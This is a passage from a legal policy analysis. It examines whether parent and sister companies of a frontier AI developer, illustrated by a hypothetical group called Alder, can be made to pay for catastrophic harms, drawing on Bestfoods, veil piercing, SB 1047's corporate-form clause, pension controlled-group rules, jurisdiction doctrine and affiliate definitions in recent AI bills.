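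### Direct liability after *Bestfoods*

The Supreme Court set out the modern approach to direct liability in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the 1998 ruling whose effect on factories Akey and Appel measured. Justice David Souter wrote the unanimous opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. The case concerned CERCLA, the federal "Superfund" law, which can require anyone who owned or operated a polluting facility to pay for its cleanup.

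In 1965, CPC International, which later renamed itself Bestfoods, created a wholly owned subsidiary called Ott II to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant continued to pollute. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, the buyer went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. Ott II no longer existed by 1989, when the federal government sued to make CPC help pay for a cleanup that would cost tens of millions of dollars.

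The trial judge found CPC liable, largely because it had chosen Ott II's directors and put its own executives into Ott II's management. The appeals court reversed by seven votes to six. It would have made a parent directly liable only for running a plant in the subsidiary's place or alongside it in a kind of joint venture. Souter thought that the trial judge's test was too broad and the appeals court's too narrow. His reasoning went as follows:

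1. CPC did not owe the cleanup costs merely because it owned Ott II. Ott II's own liability could pass to CPC only if a court pierced the veil.
2. CERCLA applies to any person who operates a facility, and a parent company is a person. If CPC operated the plant, it was liable for its own conduct.
3. Operating a facility means managing, directing or conducting the work that relates specifically to pollution, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules.
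4. The government therefore had to connect CPC with the plant. Evidence that CPC controlled Ott II was relevant to piercing, and the trial judge had mixed up the two inquiries.
5. When executives held posts at both companies, courts should presume that they were acting for Ott II in managing its affairs. The presumption weakens as their conduct moves away from normal corporate behavior, and it is weakest where an executive acts against the subsidiary's interests to benefit the parent.
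6. A parent may monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and capital budget, and set general policies without becoming an operator.

The case against CPC continued because of the role of G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs. Williams had no position at Ott II, so he could only have been acting for CPC. The trial judge had found that he issued directives on how Ott II should respond to regulators. Souter considered this enough to raise the question of whether CPC had operated the plant, and the court sent the case back for a closer look at what Williams had done.

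*U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes piercing the corporate veil and operator liability as the two main ways to hold a parent company liable under Superfund law. A parent can be liable as an operator even when a court has no reason to pierce the veil. Justice Souter quoted an example from the legal scholar Lynda Oswald, in which a parent funds its subsidiary adequately, keeps separate officers and observes every formality, but supervises the disposal of hazardous waste each day.

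For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of the plant is training and testing the model. If Holdings' own staff decided how long to train it, which dangerous abilities to test for and whether to release it, the comparison with Williams is close. But Souter was interpreting the word "operate" in one statute. Victims could rely directly on his reasoning only if an AI liability law had a comparable provision, such as the ARCH Act's management test.

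Without such a law, the victims would have to show that Holdings itself committed a tort, which in most cases means proving carelessness.

The *Bestfoods* approach also gives a parent company a reason to avoid supervising its subsidiary's safety work. Closer supervision makes the parent more likely to be liable, so a cautious lawyer might advise Holdings to stay out of it. Shavell argued for extending liability in order to reach those who could control the risk, but under *Bestfoods* a parent that could have insisted on testing and chose not to get involved may be in a better legal position than one that tried to help.

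### Alder with the facts changed

The example so far includes few details about how Holdings runs its subsidiaries. The table considers possible facts one at a time and roughly rates how useful each would be under each theory. Actual cases usually involve several of these facts at once.

| Added fact | Veil piercing | Enterprise liability | Direct liability of Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people sit on the boards of Holdings and Training One | Weak evidence by itself | Weak evidence by itself | No, if they act normally for Training One |
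| Holdings approves Training One's annual budget | Weak evidence by itself | Weak evidence by itself | No, this is ordinary supervision |
| Holdings takes Training One's cash as it pleases and keeps no proper accounts | Strong evidence | Some help | Little help |
| Engineers move freely between Training One, Training Two and Services | Some help | Strong evidence, but mainly against those companies | No, unless Holdings directs the work |
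| Holdings' safety chief, who has no post at Training One, cancels its tests | Some help | Some help | Strong evidence |
| Training One has its own board, staff and accounts, and Holdings leaves it alone | Unlikely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed |

The table simplifies the problem of shared staff. An engineer might have contracts with both Holdings and Training One and work on the same model for both. The victims would need to show which company the engineer was acting for when they made the important decision. If Holdings wrote the job descriptions and kept the records, it would have a considerable advantage in that argument.

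Budgets are a harder case. Suppose Training One asks Holdings for $60 million for extra safety testing and Holdings refuses. Holdings would call this supervision of a subsidiary's finances, which Souter allowed. The victims would reply that Holdings had made a decision about a particular safety test for a particular model. Their argument would be stronger the more Holdings knew about the model, especially if its own researchers had reviewed the risks. It would be much weaker if Holdings had given Training One a fixed sum for the year and let it choose how to spend the money.

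A genuinely separate board would protect Holdings in most cases, even though Holdings could replace the directors whenever it wanted. Any owner has the power to control its subsidiary, so courts usually need evidence that the parent misused that power or did the harmful work itself. This is why the last row is important for a drafter. A group with good lawyers can keep separate accounts, hold proper board meetings and leave $500 million in each training company, and the victims would still be $9 billion short.

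The victims' case might also be dismissed before they could find out which row they were in. Walkovszky lost his first attempt because his complaint lacked specific facts about how Carlton ran the companies. In an AI case, those facts would be in internal messages, computing logs and records of who approved each stage of training. Victims normally get access to such documents only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

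No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer's parent must pay for a catastrophe, so all of these assessments rest on analogy. The answer could also depend on which state's law governs. Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 40 of 89 cases under California law and in none of 11 under Delaware law, though 11 cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. A federal liability statute might not produce a uniform rule, because Souter left open whether state law or federal common law governs piercing under CERCLA. SB 1047 would have expressly instructed courts on corporate form, but most current bills leave courts to apply the general law.

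### The case for unlimited liability in tort

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a much simpler rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). They would keep limited liability for contract debts and abolish it for torts. A lender can charge a limited company a higher interest rate or demand security, but tort victims have no chance to do either. Limited liability therefore lets shareholders keep the profits of a dangerous business while victims bear part of its losses. As in Shavell's model, the company then takes too little care.

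Under their proposal, each shareholder would owe a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to the stock they held. Holdings owns all of Training One, so it would owe everything Training One could not pay. The same rule would apply in turn to Holdings' own shareholders. If the damages were $100 billion and Holdings could pay only $40 billion, someone with 1% of Holdings' stock would owe about $600 million of the remaining $60 billion.

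The traditional objection to shareholder liability is that it would wreck the stock market. If any shareholder might have to pay the entire debt, investors would need to know how rich the other shareholders were, and a share would be worth less to a wealthy buyer than to a poor one. Hansmann and Kraakman chose proportional liability to avoid this problem, since what each shareholder owes would not depend on the others' wealth. Until 1931, California made shareholders liable for corporate debts in proportion to their stock, although Thompson notes that it is unclear how often creditors used the rule.

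Joseph Grundfest, a securities-law scholar, objected that investors would evade even proportional liability. Those with money to lose would sell risky shares to people with few assets or beyond the reach of the courts, and could use other financial contracts to get similar returns. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that such arrangements would be costly and imperfect, and that the law could respond to them. Their reply is more convincing for moderate risks than for a catastrophe, where an investor would have much to gain from avoiding liability.

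Janet Cooper Alexander, a scholar of civil procedure, raised a more practical difficulty. A state court may have no jurisdiction over thousands of shareholders who live elsewhere and have no other connection with the state. She concluded that the proposal would probably need federal legislation, while Hansmann and Kraakman thought that the procedural obstacles could be overcome. They also addressed who should pay if the shares change hands between the harmful act and the judgment. They would hold liable the people who held the shares when claims were filed, or at an earlier date if the managers already knew by then that claims were very likely, so that informed investors could not avoid liability by selling before the bad news came out.

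These objections are much weaker against a parent that owns all of a subsidiary. Nobody trades Training One's shares, and a court can easily identify its only shareholder. A legislature could therefore make parents liable for the torts of wholly owned subsidiaries without exposing ordinary investors to new liability. The main drawback is that parents would become less willing to finance dangerous projects, but that is acceptable if the only reason to finance a project is that strangers will bear its losses. On Alder's facts, Holdings would have to pay the missing $9 billion however it had arranged the subsidiaries' boards, budgets and staff.

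## Clauses that tell courts to set corporate form aside

Hansmann and Kraakman would make Alder Holdings pay for Training One's torts whatever its reasons for creating the company. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, was much narrower. It kept limited liability as the general rule but instructed courts to override it when a corporate group had structured itself to escape payment. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court has applied the clause. But New York legislators copied it the following year, and anyone drafting a provision on shell companies would probably start from its wording.

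Suppose, for simplicity, that Training One did all of Alder's training, so it is clearly a covered developer. It owes $10 billion but has only $500 million.

### What SB 1047 required the state to prove

Under section 22606(c)(2) of the enrolled bill, the final text in FastDemocracy's record, a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and hold "affiliated entities" jointly and severally liable in some cases. It must do so if it concludes both that the entities, in developing the corporate structure among them, took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that, as a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction.

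To collect from Holdings, the state would therefore have to show that:

1. A developer violated the act.
2. Holdings and the developer are affiliated.
3. The affiliated companies took steps in building the corporate structure.
4. They did so in order to limit or avoid liability.
5. Doing so was unreasonable.
6. Those steps are the reason that the state cannot recover in full.

The first item matters because SB 1047 mainly required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm and did not impose strict liability. If Training One had taken reasonable care and the model still caused a catastrophe, the company would probably not have violated the bill, and its affiliates would have had no liability to share.

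The bill never defines "affiliated entities." A wholly owned subsidiary clearly qualifies, but a court would have had to borrow a test from some other statute to decide whether a fund that owns 30% of a developer and appoints two of its directors does too.

The bill is also vague about timing. The steps must be taken "in the development of the corporate structure", which clearly covers creating Training One with too little money. But if Holdings funded the company properly and drained its cash three years later, it could argue that the withdrawals didn't change the corporate structure. That would be an odd result, since taking money out is among the strongest evidence in an ordinary veil-piercing case.

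The key words in the clause are "purposely and unreasonably." It needs "unreasonably," or a similar word, because limiting liability is a normal and lawful reason to form a company, as Judge Fuld held in the New York taxi case. But the bill doesn't define what is unreasonable. A court might compare the subsidiary's capital with the risks of its business, as Justice Traynor did in the swimming pool case. It might instead look for a business reason for the structure, or compare the structure with what other developers do. These tests could easily lead to different results for Training One, whose capital is more than its expected losses but far less than its possible losses.

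The wording about recovery is easier to satisfy because the structure only has to be one that "would" frustrate recovery. The state could presumably raise the point without first trying and failing to collect. It could prove most of the point from Training One's balance sheet, since 95% of the damages would be out of reach. If Holdings kept the only copy of the model's weights, an injunction ordering Training One to shut the model down would also be ineffective.

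A court that reached both conclusions was to impose liability "to the maximum extent allowed by law". This sounds like an instruction to go as far as possible, but it also implies that other law sets a limit, and the two sides would disagree about which law. Holdings would say that it includes the ordinary rules on corporate separateness. The state would reply that the clause is itself a law that changes those rules in California, so the phrase can refer only to limits that California's legislature cannot remove, such as the Constitution and federal statutes. The state's reading seems better, because Holdings' reading would leave the clause with almost no effect. A drafter could avoid the argument by naming the limits.

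Only the Attorney General could have used the clause, because it covered recovery "under this section" and section 22606 gave the right to sue to that office. Victims who brought their own negligence suits would have had to rely on the general law of veil piercing. The Attorney General could have sought damages as well as penalties, but it is unclear whether victims would have received the damages. A June 2024 draft had provided for damages "to persons aggrieved". The final text dropped those words and specified only where penalties would go, which was a state enforcement fund.

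### What the clause adds to veil piercing

Unlike ordinary veil piercing, SB 1047 did not require unity of interest, and this is its main advantage over the general law. Holdings could keep separate accounts, appoint an independent board and hold every meeting on time, and still be liable if it had created Training One to leave victims unpaid.

The clause also applies directly to sister companies, so the state could collect from Alder Services without proving that the subsidiaries formed a single enterprise. The word "shall" removes the discretion a court normally has when it decides whether piercing the corporate veil would be fair.

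In exchange, the state has to prove intent. Traynor's rule let a plaintiff rely on inadequate capital together with active participation, neither of which requires evidence of motive. On some facts, SB 1047's clause would therefore be harder to satisfy than ordinary California law. The state would have been no worse off, because SB 1047 expressly preserved other laws and the Attorney General could have argued both the clause and ordinary law.

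Requiring several separate findings also weakens deterrence. Suppose a strict-liability bill borrowed the clause, and Holdings' lawyers thought a court was 80% likely to find against it on each of purpose, unreasonableness and causation. If the findings are independent, the chance of all three is about 51%. That is below the 58% at which the safety testing became worth buying, so Holdings would still skip the testing even though it expected to lose on each point.

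### How the wording changed

The clause was in the bill by March 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, introduces it with the words "Anticipating potential corporate shell games" and restates its two conditions. At that stage the bill also made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties in general. The June draft, also in FastDemocracy's record, kept this liability only for affiliates.

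Between June and August, legislators changed the clause in four ways.

| Point | Draft of 5 June 2024 | Enrolled text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took the steps | "Steps were taken", by anyone | The affiliated entities took them | Narrower |
| Link between the steps and the shortfall | None required | The shortfall must result from the steps | Narrower |
| What the state cannot recover | Penalties or an injunction | Penalties, damages or an injunction | Wider |
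| Outer limit | None stated | "Maximum extent allowed by law" | Unclear |

The addition of damages was the most valuable change. Both versions capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If Training One had spent $300 million on computing, it would owe a penalty of at most $30 million, which it could easily pay. Under the June wording, which did not cover damages, Holdings could have argued that its structure did not frustrate any recovery the clause covered, even though $9.5 billion of damages remained unpaid.

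The June wording, "steps were taken", covered steps by anyone, while the later wording covers only steps by the affiliated entities. The people who design a corporate group are often its founders, its early investors or a previous owner. If the founders set up Holdings and Training One on the same day, neither company existed when they chose the structure. A court might attribute the founders' purpose to the companies, but under the June wording it would not have had to decide whether to do so.

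The committee worried that the word "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret. It explained this clause without singling it out for criticism, but the clause's use of "unreasonably" has the same problem.

The clause next appeared in New York. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes Assembly member Bores's bill as inspired by SB 1047, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the proposal to 5 March 2025. The Senate version followed on 27 March. In both versions as introduced, section 1423(2)(b) repeats California's final wording almost exactly, with "large developer" in place of "developer".

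The drafters seem to have copied it without adjusting it to its new surroundings. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the Senate text, refers to a structure that would frustrate the recovery of "damages", but the list of remedies just above contains only penalties, injunctions and declarations. New York State Legislature records show the same mismatch in the Assembly text. The penalty for a first safety violation could not exceed 5% of the developer's computing costs, or $15 million on a $300 million total. Only a very empty shell would be unable to pay that, so the clause would have done little against a company like Training One. (These drafts show how the clause spread, not what the rewritten act that Hochul signed requires.)

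Eight organizations and one individual signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter opposing the New York bill. The letter objected that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models and that New York would in effect regulate the whole country. It did not mention the clause on corporate form, which the signatories had little reason to contest because the penalties were so small.

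The ARCH Act has no clause telling courts to set corporate form aside, although it would create much larger liabilities. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the bill, instead defined "developer" to include affiliates that meet a test of day-to-day management. The bill preserves other legal claims, so victims could still ask a court to pierce the corporate veil. But a parent company that stayed out of day-to-day management would face only the general law.

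### Tax subsidiaries, old structures and mixed motives

A purpose test works best when a group has put its plan in writing. If an email from Holdings' finance director proposes putting the training in a $500 million company "so that nobody can touch the rest", the state has most of the proof it needs. The state is unlikely to get such direct evidence, because lawyers usually advise on corporate structures and attorney-client privilege would normally keep their advice out of court. Privilege doesn't protect advice that furthers a crime or fraud, but forming a company to limit liability is neither. The state would have to infer purpose from the timing, the amount of capital, the weakness of any other explanation and similar evidence.

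Other explanations for a separate company are easy to find. Suppose a bank will lend Training One money for chips only if the chips sit in a separate company, where the group's other creditors cannot seize them. Holdings agrees because the loan is cheaper. It has not tried to avoid liability to victims, so the clause does not apply, yet the victims are just as badly off as they would be with a deliberate shell. The same is true of a subsidiary formed to obtain a tax credit.

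A structure that predates the bill raises a different problem. If Holdings created Training One in 2019 to run a cloud-computing business, it could hardly have been trying to avoid a frontier AI statute that nobody had proposed. The state might answer that the clause refers to "liability" in general, and that companies already knew they could be liable for negligence. But it would still have to identify a step the group took to avoid liability. Moving the training into Training One after the bill appeared might count, but leaving an old company in place does not seem to. A drafter could close part of this gap by covering groups that "create, use or maintain" a structure for that purpose.

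This matters in practice because of the transition period. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its penalties for harm would have applied only to violations from January 2026. A developer would have had almost two years to reorganize, and the new structure would have looked more like an established business arrangement with each month that passed.

Companies probably choose most structures for several reasons. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, for example, reportedly had liability, tax and debt advantages. SB 1047 does not specify whether avoiding liability has to be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. If it must be the only purpose, almost any parent company could escape the clause by documenting a second. If it need only be one of several, the clause would apply to nearly every subsidiary in America, and courts would have to rely on the word "unreasonably" to identify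 the abusive ones. A standard in between, such as "a principal purpose", is more sensible, and federal pension law already uses that phrase.

### Pension law's 80% rule

Pension law also contains the clearest alternative to a test based on purpose. Many American employers contribute to pension plans shared with other companies in their industry. Under a 1980 federal statute, an employer that leaves an underfunded plan must pay its share of the shortfall, known as withdrawal liability. A company could avoid that liability by putting its unionized workforce in a subsidiary with no assets.

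The statute therefore treats all "trades or businesses" under common control as a single employer. This controlled-group rule makes each member liable for the whole sum. Under the regulations, a parent controls a subsidiary if it owns at least 80% of its stock, by voting power or value. The plan doesn't have to show that anyone intended to avoid liability, that the parent ran the subsidiary or that the subsidiary was short of capital.

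Under this rule, Alder's Holdings owes the missing $9.5 billion because it owns 100% of Training One and runs a business. The result is the same for the tax subsidiary, the 2019 cloud company and the structure with mixed motives. Holdings knows about this liability before it trains the model, so it has a reason to buy the testing.

The hard case is *Sun Capital*, which was litigated in the federal courts in New England for most of a decade. In 2007, two investment funds run by the private equity firm Sun Capital Advisors bought Scott Brass, a metal manufacturer in Rhode Island, with one fund taking 70% and the other 30%. Scott Brass went bankrupt the next year, and its Teamsters pension plan demanded about $4.5 million from the funds, more than the $3 million they had invested.

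The funds said they chose the split partly because they were at different points in their investment cycles and wanted to diversify. They acknowledged that they also wanted to stay under 80% and avoid pension liability.

The litigation tested both parts of the rule. In 2013, the First Circuit Court of Appeals held that the 70% fund was a trade or business rather than a passive investor, because it was actively involved in managing Scott Brass through related companies and received an economic benefit from the management fees. The court sent the question of common control back to the trial judge, who found in 2016 that the two funds had in substance formed a partnership that owned all of Scott Brass, which put them over the ownership threshold. The First Circuit reversed in 2019, so the plan could not collect from either fund. Although the same two men controlled both funds, the funds had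 mostly different investors, kept separate books, filed separate tax returns and had disclaimed any partnership.

The statute also has a purpose test: if "a principal purpose" of a transaction is to avoid withdrawal liability, a court must apply the statute as though the transaction had not happened. In 2013, the court held that this test did not make the funds liable. If the court ignored the funds' purchase of Scott Brass, they would own none of the company. To find them liable, the court would have had to invent a different purchase in which one fund bought 80% or more, and the statute did not allow that.

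An anti-avoidance clause in an AI bill has to state what replaces the arrangement that the court ignores. SB 1047 does this better than pension law, because a court that finds the forbidden purpose imposes joint and several liability on the affiliates and does not have to reconstruct a hypothetical transaction.

*Sun Capital* also shows how cheaply a group can avoid an ownership threshold. Holdings could sell 21% of Training One to a friendly investor, keep control of the board and fall to 79%. If Training One were worth $500 million, the investor would pay about $105 million for that stake. A threshold of more than 50% would be harder to avoid without giving up control of the votes, and it would have covered the Sun fund that held 70% without counting any other fund's stake. The bill could also add together the holdings of funds under common management. Even then, a percentage test would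 miss some groups that control a company through contracts or special shares.

### Certainty against overreach

The main objection to a bright-line rule is that it covers parent companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose Holdings gives Training One $5 billion, buys insurance and leaves a competent board in charge. If a $10 billion accident follows, Holdings must still pay whatever Training One's assets and the insurance don't cover. This will not trouble supporters of strict liability, but it is harder to defend in a bill based on negligence.

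The objection is stronger for sister companies. If the Alder group also owned a tractor manufacturer, the pension rule would expose that company's assets to the AI claim, and its suppliers and lenders might lose money because of a model they had no connection to. The tractor company could not have made the model safer, so Shavell's argument for extending liability does not apply to it. A bill could therefore make parents liable up the chain of ownership but hold a sister company liable only if it worked on the model or profited from it.

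Pension debts are also easier to estimate. A buyer can ask the plan for a figure before it acquires the employer, and the total has a calculable limit. Nobody can give Holdings a comparable figure for liability from a frontier model. Faced with unlimited exposure, a rich company might refuse to buy a struggling laboratory that it would have managed more carefully, and the laboratory would continue with $500 million and no parent. This problem could be serious, but nobody knows how often it would occur, and Brooks's oil-shipping figures suggest otherwise.

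A rebuttable presumption is a possible compromise. If a majority-owned subsidiary cannot pay, the court would presume that the group had structured itself unreasonably to avoid liability, and the parent could try to prove otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the party that has the documents. It would also help the state or the victims survive an early motion to dismiss, the stage at which Walkovszky's first complaint failed.

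For the presumption to work, the bill would have to place the burden of persuasion on the parent, so that Holdings would lose if the court remained unsure. Some presumptions disappear once the opponent produces evidence, and Holdings could meet that requirement with a tax memorandum produced in an afternoon.

The clause would also have to define what rebuts the presumption. If any genuine business reason is enough, a subsidiary set up for tax reasons would escape again, and the presumption would solve only the problem of proof. A test that fits the economics better would accept only evidence that the subsidiary had enough capital or insurance for the risks it was taking. Motive would then matter much less, and the rule would begin to resemble a requirement to hold money in advance.

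The table compares the rules on the harder facts, assuming that the presumption applies above 50% ownership and that adequate funding is the only defence.

| Facts | SB 1047's purpose test | 80% rule | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary created for tax or financing reasons | Parent probably not liable | Liable | Liable unless funding was adequate |
| Structure older than the law | Doubtful | Liable | Liable unless funding was adequate |
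| Mixed motives | Depends on how large a part avoidance played | Liable | Liable unless funding was adequate |
| Parent sells 21% to stay below 80% | Liable if the state proves purpose and unreasonableness | Not liable | Liable unless funding was adequate |
| Well-funded subsidiary, even larger accident | Probably not liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Independent start-up with no parent | Nobody to add | Nobody to add | Nobody to add |

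A bright line for majority-owned subsidiaries looks like the better main rule for a strict-liability bill, because motive has little to do with whether victims go unpaid. A purpose test is still useful for arrangements just outside the line, like the 79% subsidiary. A bill with both is stronger than a bill with only one, provided the purpose test gives courts a remedy they can apply.

### How far one state's law can reach

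A state may have trouble enforcing even the best of these clauses against a company based elsewhere. Suppose California enacts one, Training One and Holdings are both Delaware corporations, and Holdings has its headquarters in Texas.

Holdings would first invoke the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its shareholders. The doctrine spares companies from 50 conflicting sets of rules. Veil piercing fits it awkwardly, because piercing concerns what outsiders can collect. In *First National City Bank v. Bancec* (1983), the Supreme Court noted that other principles apply when the rights of third parties are at issue. Many courts nevertheless use the law of the state of incorporation to decide whether shareholders owe a company's debts, as does the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential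 summary of American doctrine. In this example, that would mean Delaware law, under which Thompson found no successful piercing claims in his small sample.

The wording of the clause can reduce the risk that a court will apply the law of the state of incorporation. An instruction to "disregard corporate formalities" sounds like veil piercing, which makes it easier for a Delaware company to argue that Delaware law governs. A provision that makes a frontier developer's parent liable in its own right for harm in California looks more like tort law, and states regularly apply their own tort law to injuries within their borders. The legislature could also state that the provision applies wherever the companies are incorporated. California's courts would generally follow that instruction within constitutional limits, but a Delaware or Texas court hearing the same claim would not have to.

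That makes it important to sue Holdings in California, which requires the court to have personal jurisdiction, or power over the defendant. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine plaintiffs sued Mercedes-Benz's German parent in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged conduct during the country's dictatorship. They relied on the California business of a different subsidiary, which distributed the cars in the United States. The Supreme Court held that a company is open to suit on any subject only where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. The distributor's California business did not make Daimler at home there, even if it counted as Daimler's own.

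*Daimler* does not protect a parent from claims connected with its own conduct in the state. If Holdings' staff directed the training at a California laboratory, or Holdings marketed the model there, a California court could probably hear a claim arising from that conduct. Owning Training One would not normally be enough to give the court jurisdiction over Holdings. The detached parent, which already does well under *Bestfoods*, therefore has an advantage on jurisdiction too.

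A bright-line liability rule does not by itself give a court jurisdiction over a parent company. In *Central States v. Reimer Express World* (2000), a pension plan sought withdrawal liability from a Canadian parent under the controlled-group rule. The Seventh Circuit held that the court lacked jurisdiction because the parent had respected its subsidiary's separateness and did not have sufficient contacts of its own. The plan therefore could not recover from the parent in that court, even if the parent owed the money under the statute.

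Victims could still sue Holdings at home in Texas or Delaware and hope the court there applied California's statute. A foreign parent may not be at home in any American state, and a foreign court might refuse to enforce an American judgment, particularly one with punitive damages.

A state could avoid this problem by getting the parent to consent to being sued there. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a Pennsylvania law under which an out-of-state company that registers to do business there agrees to be sued there on any claim. Holdings might never register in California, but the state could bar Training One from offering a frontier model there until Holdings had agreed in writing to jurisdiction and liability. Holdings could challenge this condition as a burden on interstate commerce, an issue *Mallory* left open. If the condition survived, a California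 court could enter judgment against Holdings, and courts in other states would generally have to enforce that judgment.

Congress could also displace a state clause, but it has not yet done so. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reported a June draft that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That bar might well have covered developer liability. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as only one part of its sponsors' earlier draft. The act's preemption is narrower and would probably not displace a clause on corporate form.

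## Who counts as the developer in a corporate group

A rule that makes parent companies pay has to define which companies it covers. Frontier AI bills usually do this with the word "affiliate", which they use in two ways. In the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois, affiliates' revenue helps determine whether a developer is large. In the ARCH Act, some affiliates are themselves developers and owe damages. Copying the transparency laws' clause into a liability bill will therefore not make Alder Holdings liable.

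As in the last section, assume that Training One did all of the group's training.

### Affiliates that only measure size

California's SB 53 defines affiliates to include companies linked by control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York and Illinois later adopted the same wording. All three laws call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's test was originally based on computing, but its 2026 rewrite replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

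Suppose Training One sells nothing and Alder Services earns $2 billion a year. Training One is then a "large frontier developer", because Services' revenue counts. It has to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it for ignoring the framework. But the law places these duties only on the developer itself, so Holdings and Services have no duties of their own unless they also trained a frontier model.

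| Text | Operative words | What affiliates do | Who has the duty or liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | "together with its affiliates" | Add revenue toward $500 million | The frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act | "together with its affiliates" | Add revenue and AI spending | The frontier developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "affiliated entities" | Share liability if a court finds purposeful and unreasonable avoidance | The developer, and its affiliates after that finding |
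| ARCH Act | "day-to-day managerial authority" | Become developers if they control through that authority | Every developer in the chain of development |

The three laws also don't specify whether payments between affiliates count toward the revenue threshold. Suppose Services earns $300 million from customers and pays Training One $250 million to license the model. Their gross revenues total $550 million, which is over the threshold, but the group has received only $300 million from outside. "Collectively" suggests treating the group as one business and ignoring payments between affiliates, while "gross" suggests including them. A drafter could settle this by specifying revenue from outside the group.

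The New York and Illinois rules may apply more broadly than the table shows, because the New York State Senate text and the Illinois General Assembly text both define "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". If Holdings, Training One and Services followed a common plan to build the model, a regulator could argue that the three together are the "person" that trained it, so the duties apply to all of them.

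Holdings could reasonably answer that the legislature would not have needed to add affiliates' revenue to the developer's if a corporate group were always one person. The argument for treating a group as one person is therefore strongest where evidence beyond common ownership shows a shared plan. Neither law specifies who pays a penalty that a group owes. Even so, the phrase would be useful in a liability bill, and the ARCH Act does not define "person".

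### The FRONTIER Act and direct control

The bill that Representative Obernolte brought to the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 also combines a developer with its affiliates, but it measures them over the previous 36 months and looks at spending as well as revenue:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
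- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Large developers have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Very large ones also need an assessment by a federally licensed organization. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for these categories by regulation, but not lower them.

The spending condition is sensible, because a company can train a dangerous model long before it earns much. But the bill requires both conditions, so a rich laboratory with no product does not count as large. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. If it had trained a frontier model then, it would not have counted as large under either the FRONTIER Act or SB 53.

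A more basic problem is that the FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate", read literally, covers a grandparent company but not a parent. An entity is an affiliate if it "controls another entity through an intermediary", if the other entity controls it through that intermediary, or if the two are under common control through it. SB 53's definition includes control "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act leaves those words out.

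On Alder's facts, Holdings owns Training One directly, with no company in between. Suppose that over three years Training One earns $60 million and spends $600 million on AI development, while Holdings spends another $600 million on AI development itself. Together they pass the $1 billion mark. If Holdings is not an affiliate, its spending doesn't count and Training One is not large. Holdings' spending would count only if the group put another company between them, so the simplest possible structure would also be the one that avoids the rule. (Services is harder to place. Holdings controls both Services and Training One directly, but a court might treat Holdings as the intermediary that connects them.)

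This looks like a mistake, because no policy reason explains why a grandparent's spending should count and a parent's should not. The text shows other signs of hasty editing. The definition of "frontier developer" refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions have numbers instead of letters. A court might read the missing words back in. But courts correct a statute's wording only when the error is obvious, and a developer could argue that Congress writes "directly or indirectly" when it means to cover both.

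In the FRONTIER Act, the error could at worst exempt some groups from disclosure and audit duties. In a liability bill that made affiliates pay, the same definition could release the direct parent from liability, and the parent is usually the defendant with the money. Restoring SB 53's wording would remove the problem.

### The ARCH Act's management test

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act gives victims two ways to treat Holdings as a developer. Holdings might itself qualify if it "conducted or directed" a training run above the threshold and also "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. If Holdings gave Training One a detailed training plan and owns the resulting weights, it seems to meet both conditions.

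Otherwise, victims would have to rely on the affiliate clause. It covers anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, but only if that control is "day-to-day managerial authority" over how AI models are developed, trained, evaluated or released. Passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members do not count as developers unless they exercise that authority.

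Owning 100% of Training One is therefore not enough. Holdings has to manage the AI work, and several parts of the test are open to dispute:

- **Having authority or using it.** The main clause requires "authority", which Holdings might have under Training One's bylaws without ever using it. The exclusion refers to people who do not "exercise" authority. A court reading the two together would probably require actual management, but a sole owner that appoints the whole board is hardly a typical "passive investor".
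- **How often is "day-to-day".** Suppose that Holdings' chief executive approves every release, which happens three times a year. Each decision may matter more than a month of routine management, but Holdings could say that three decisions a year are not day-to-day authority.
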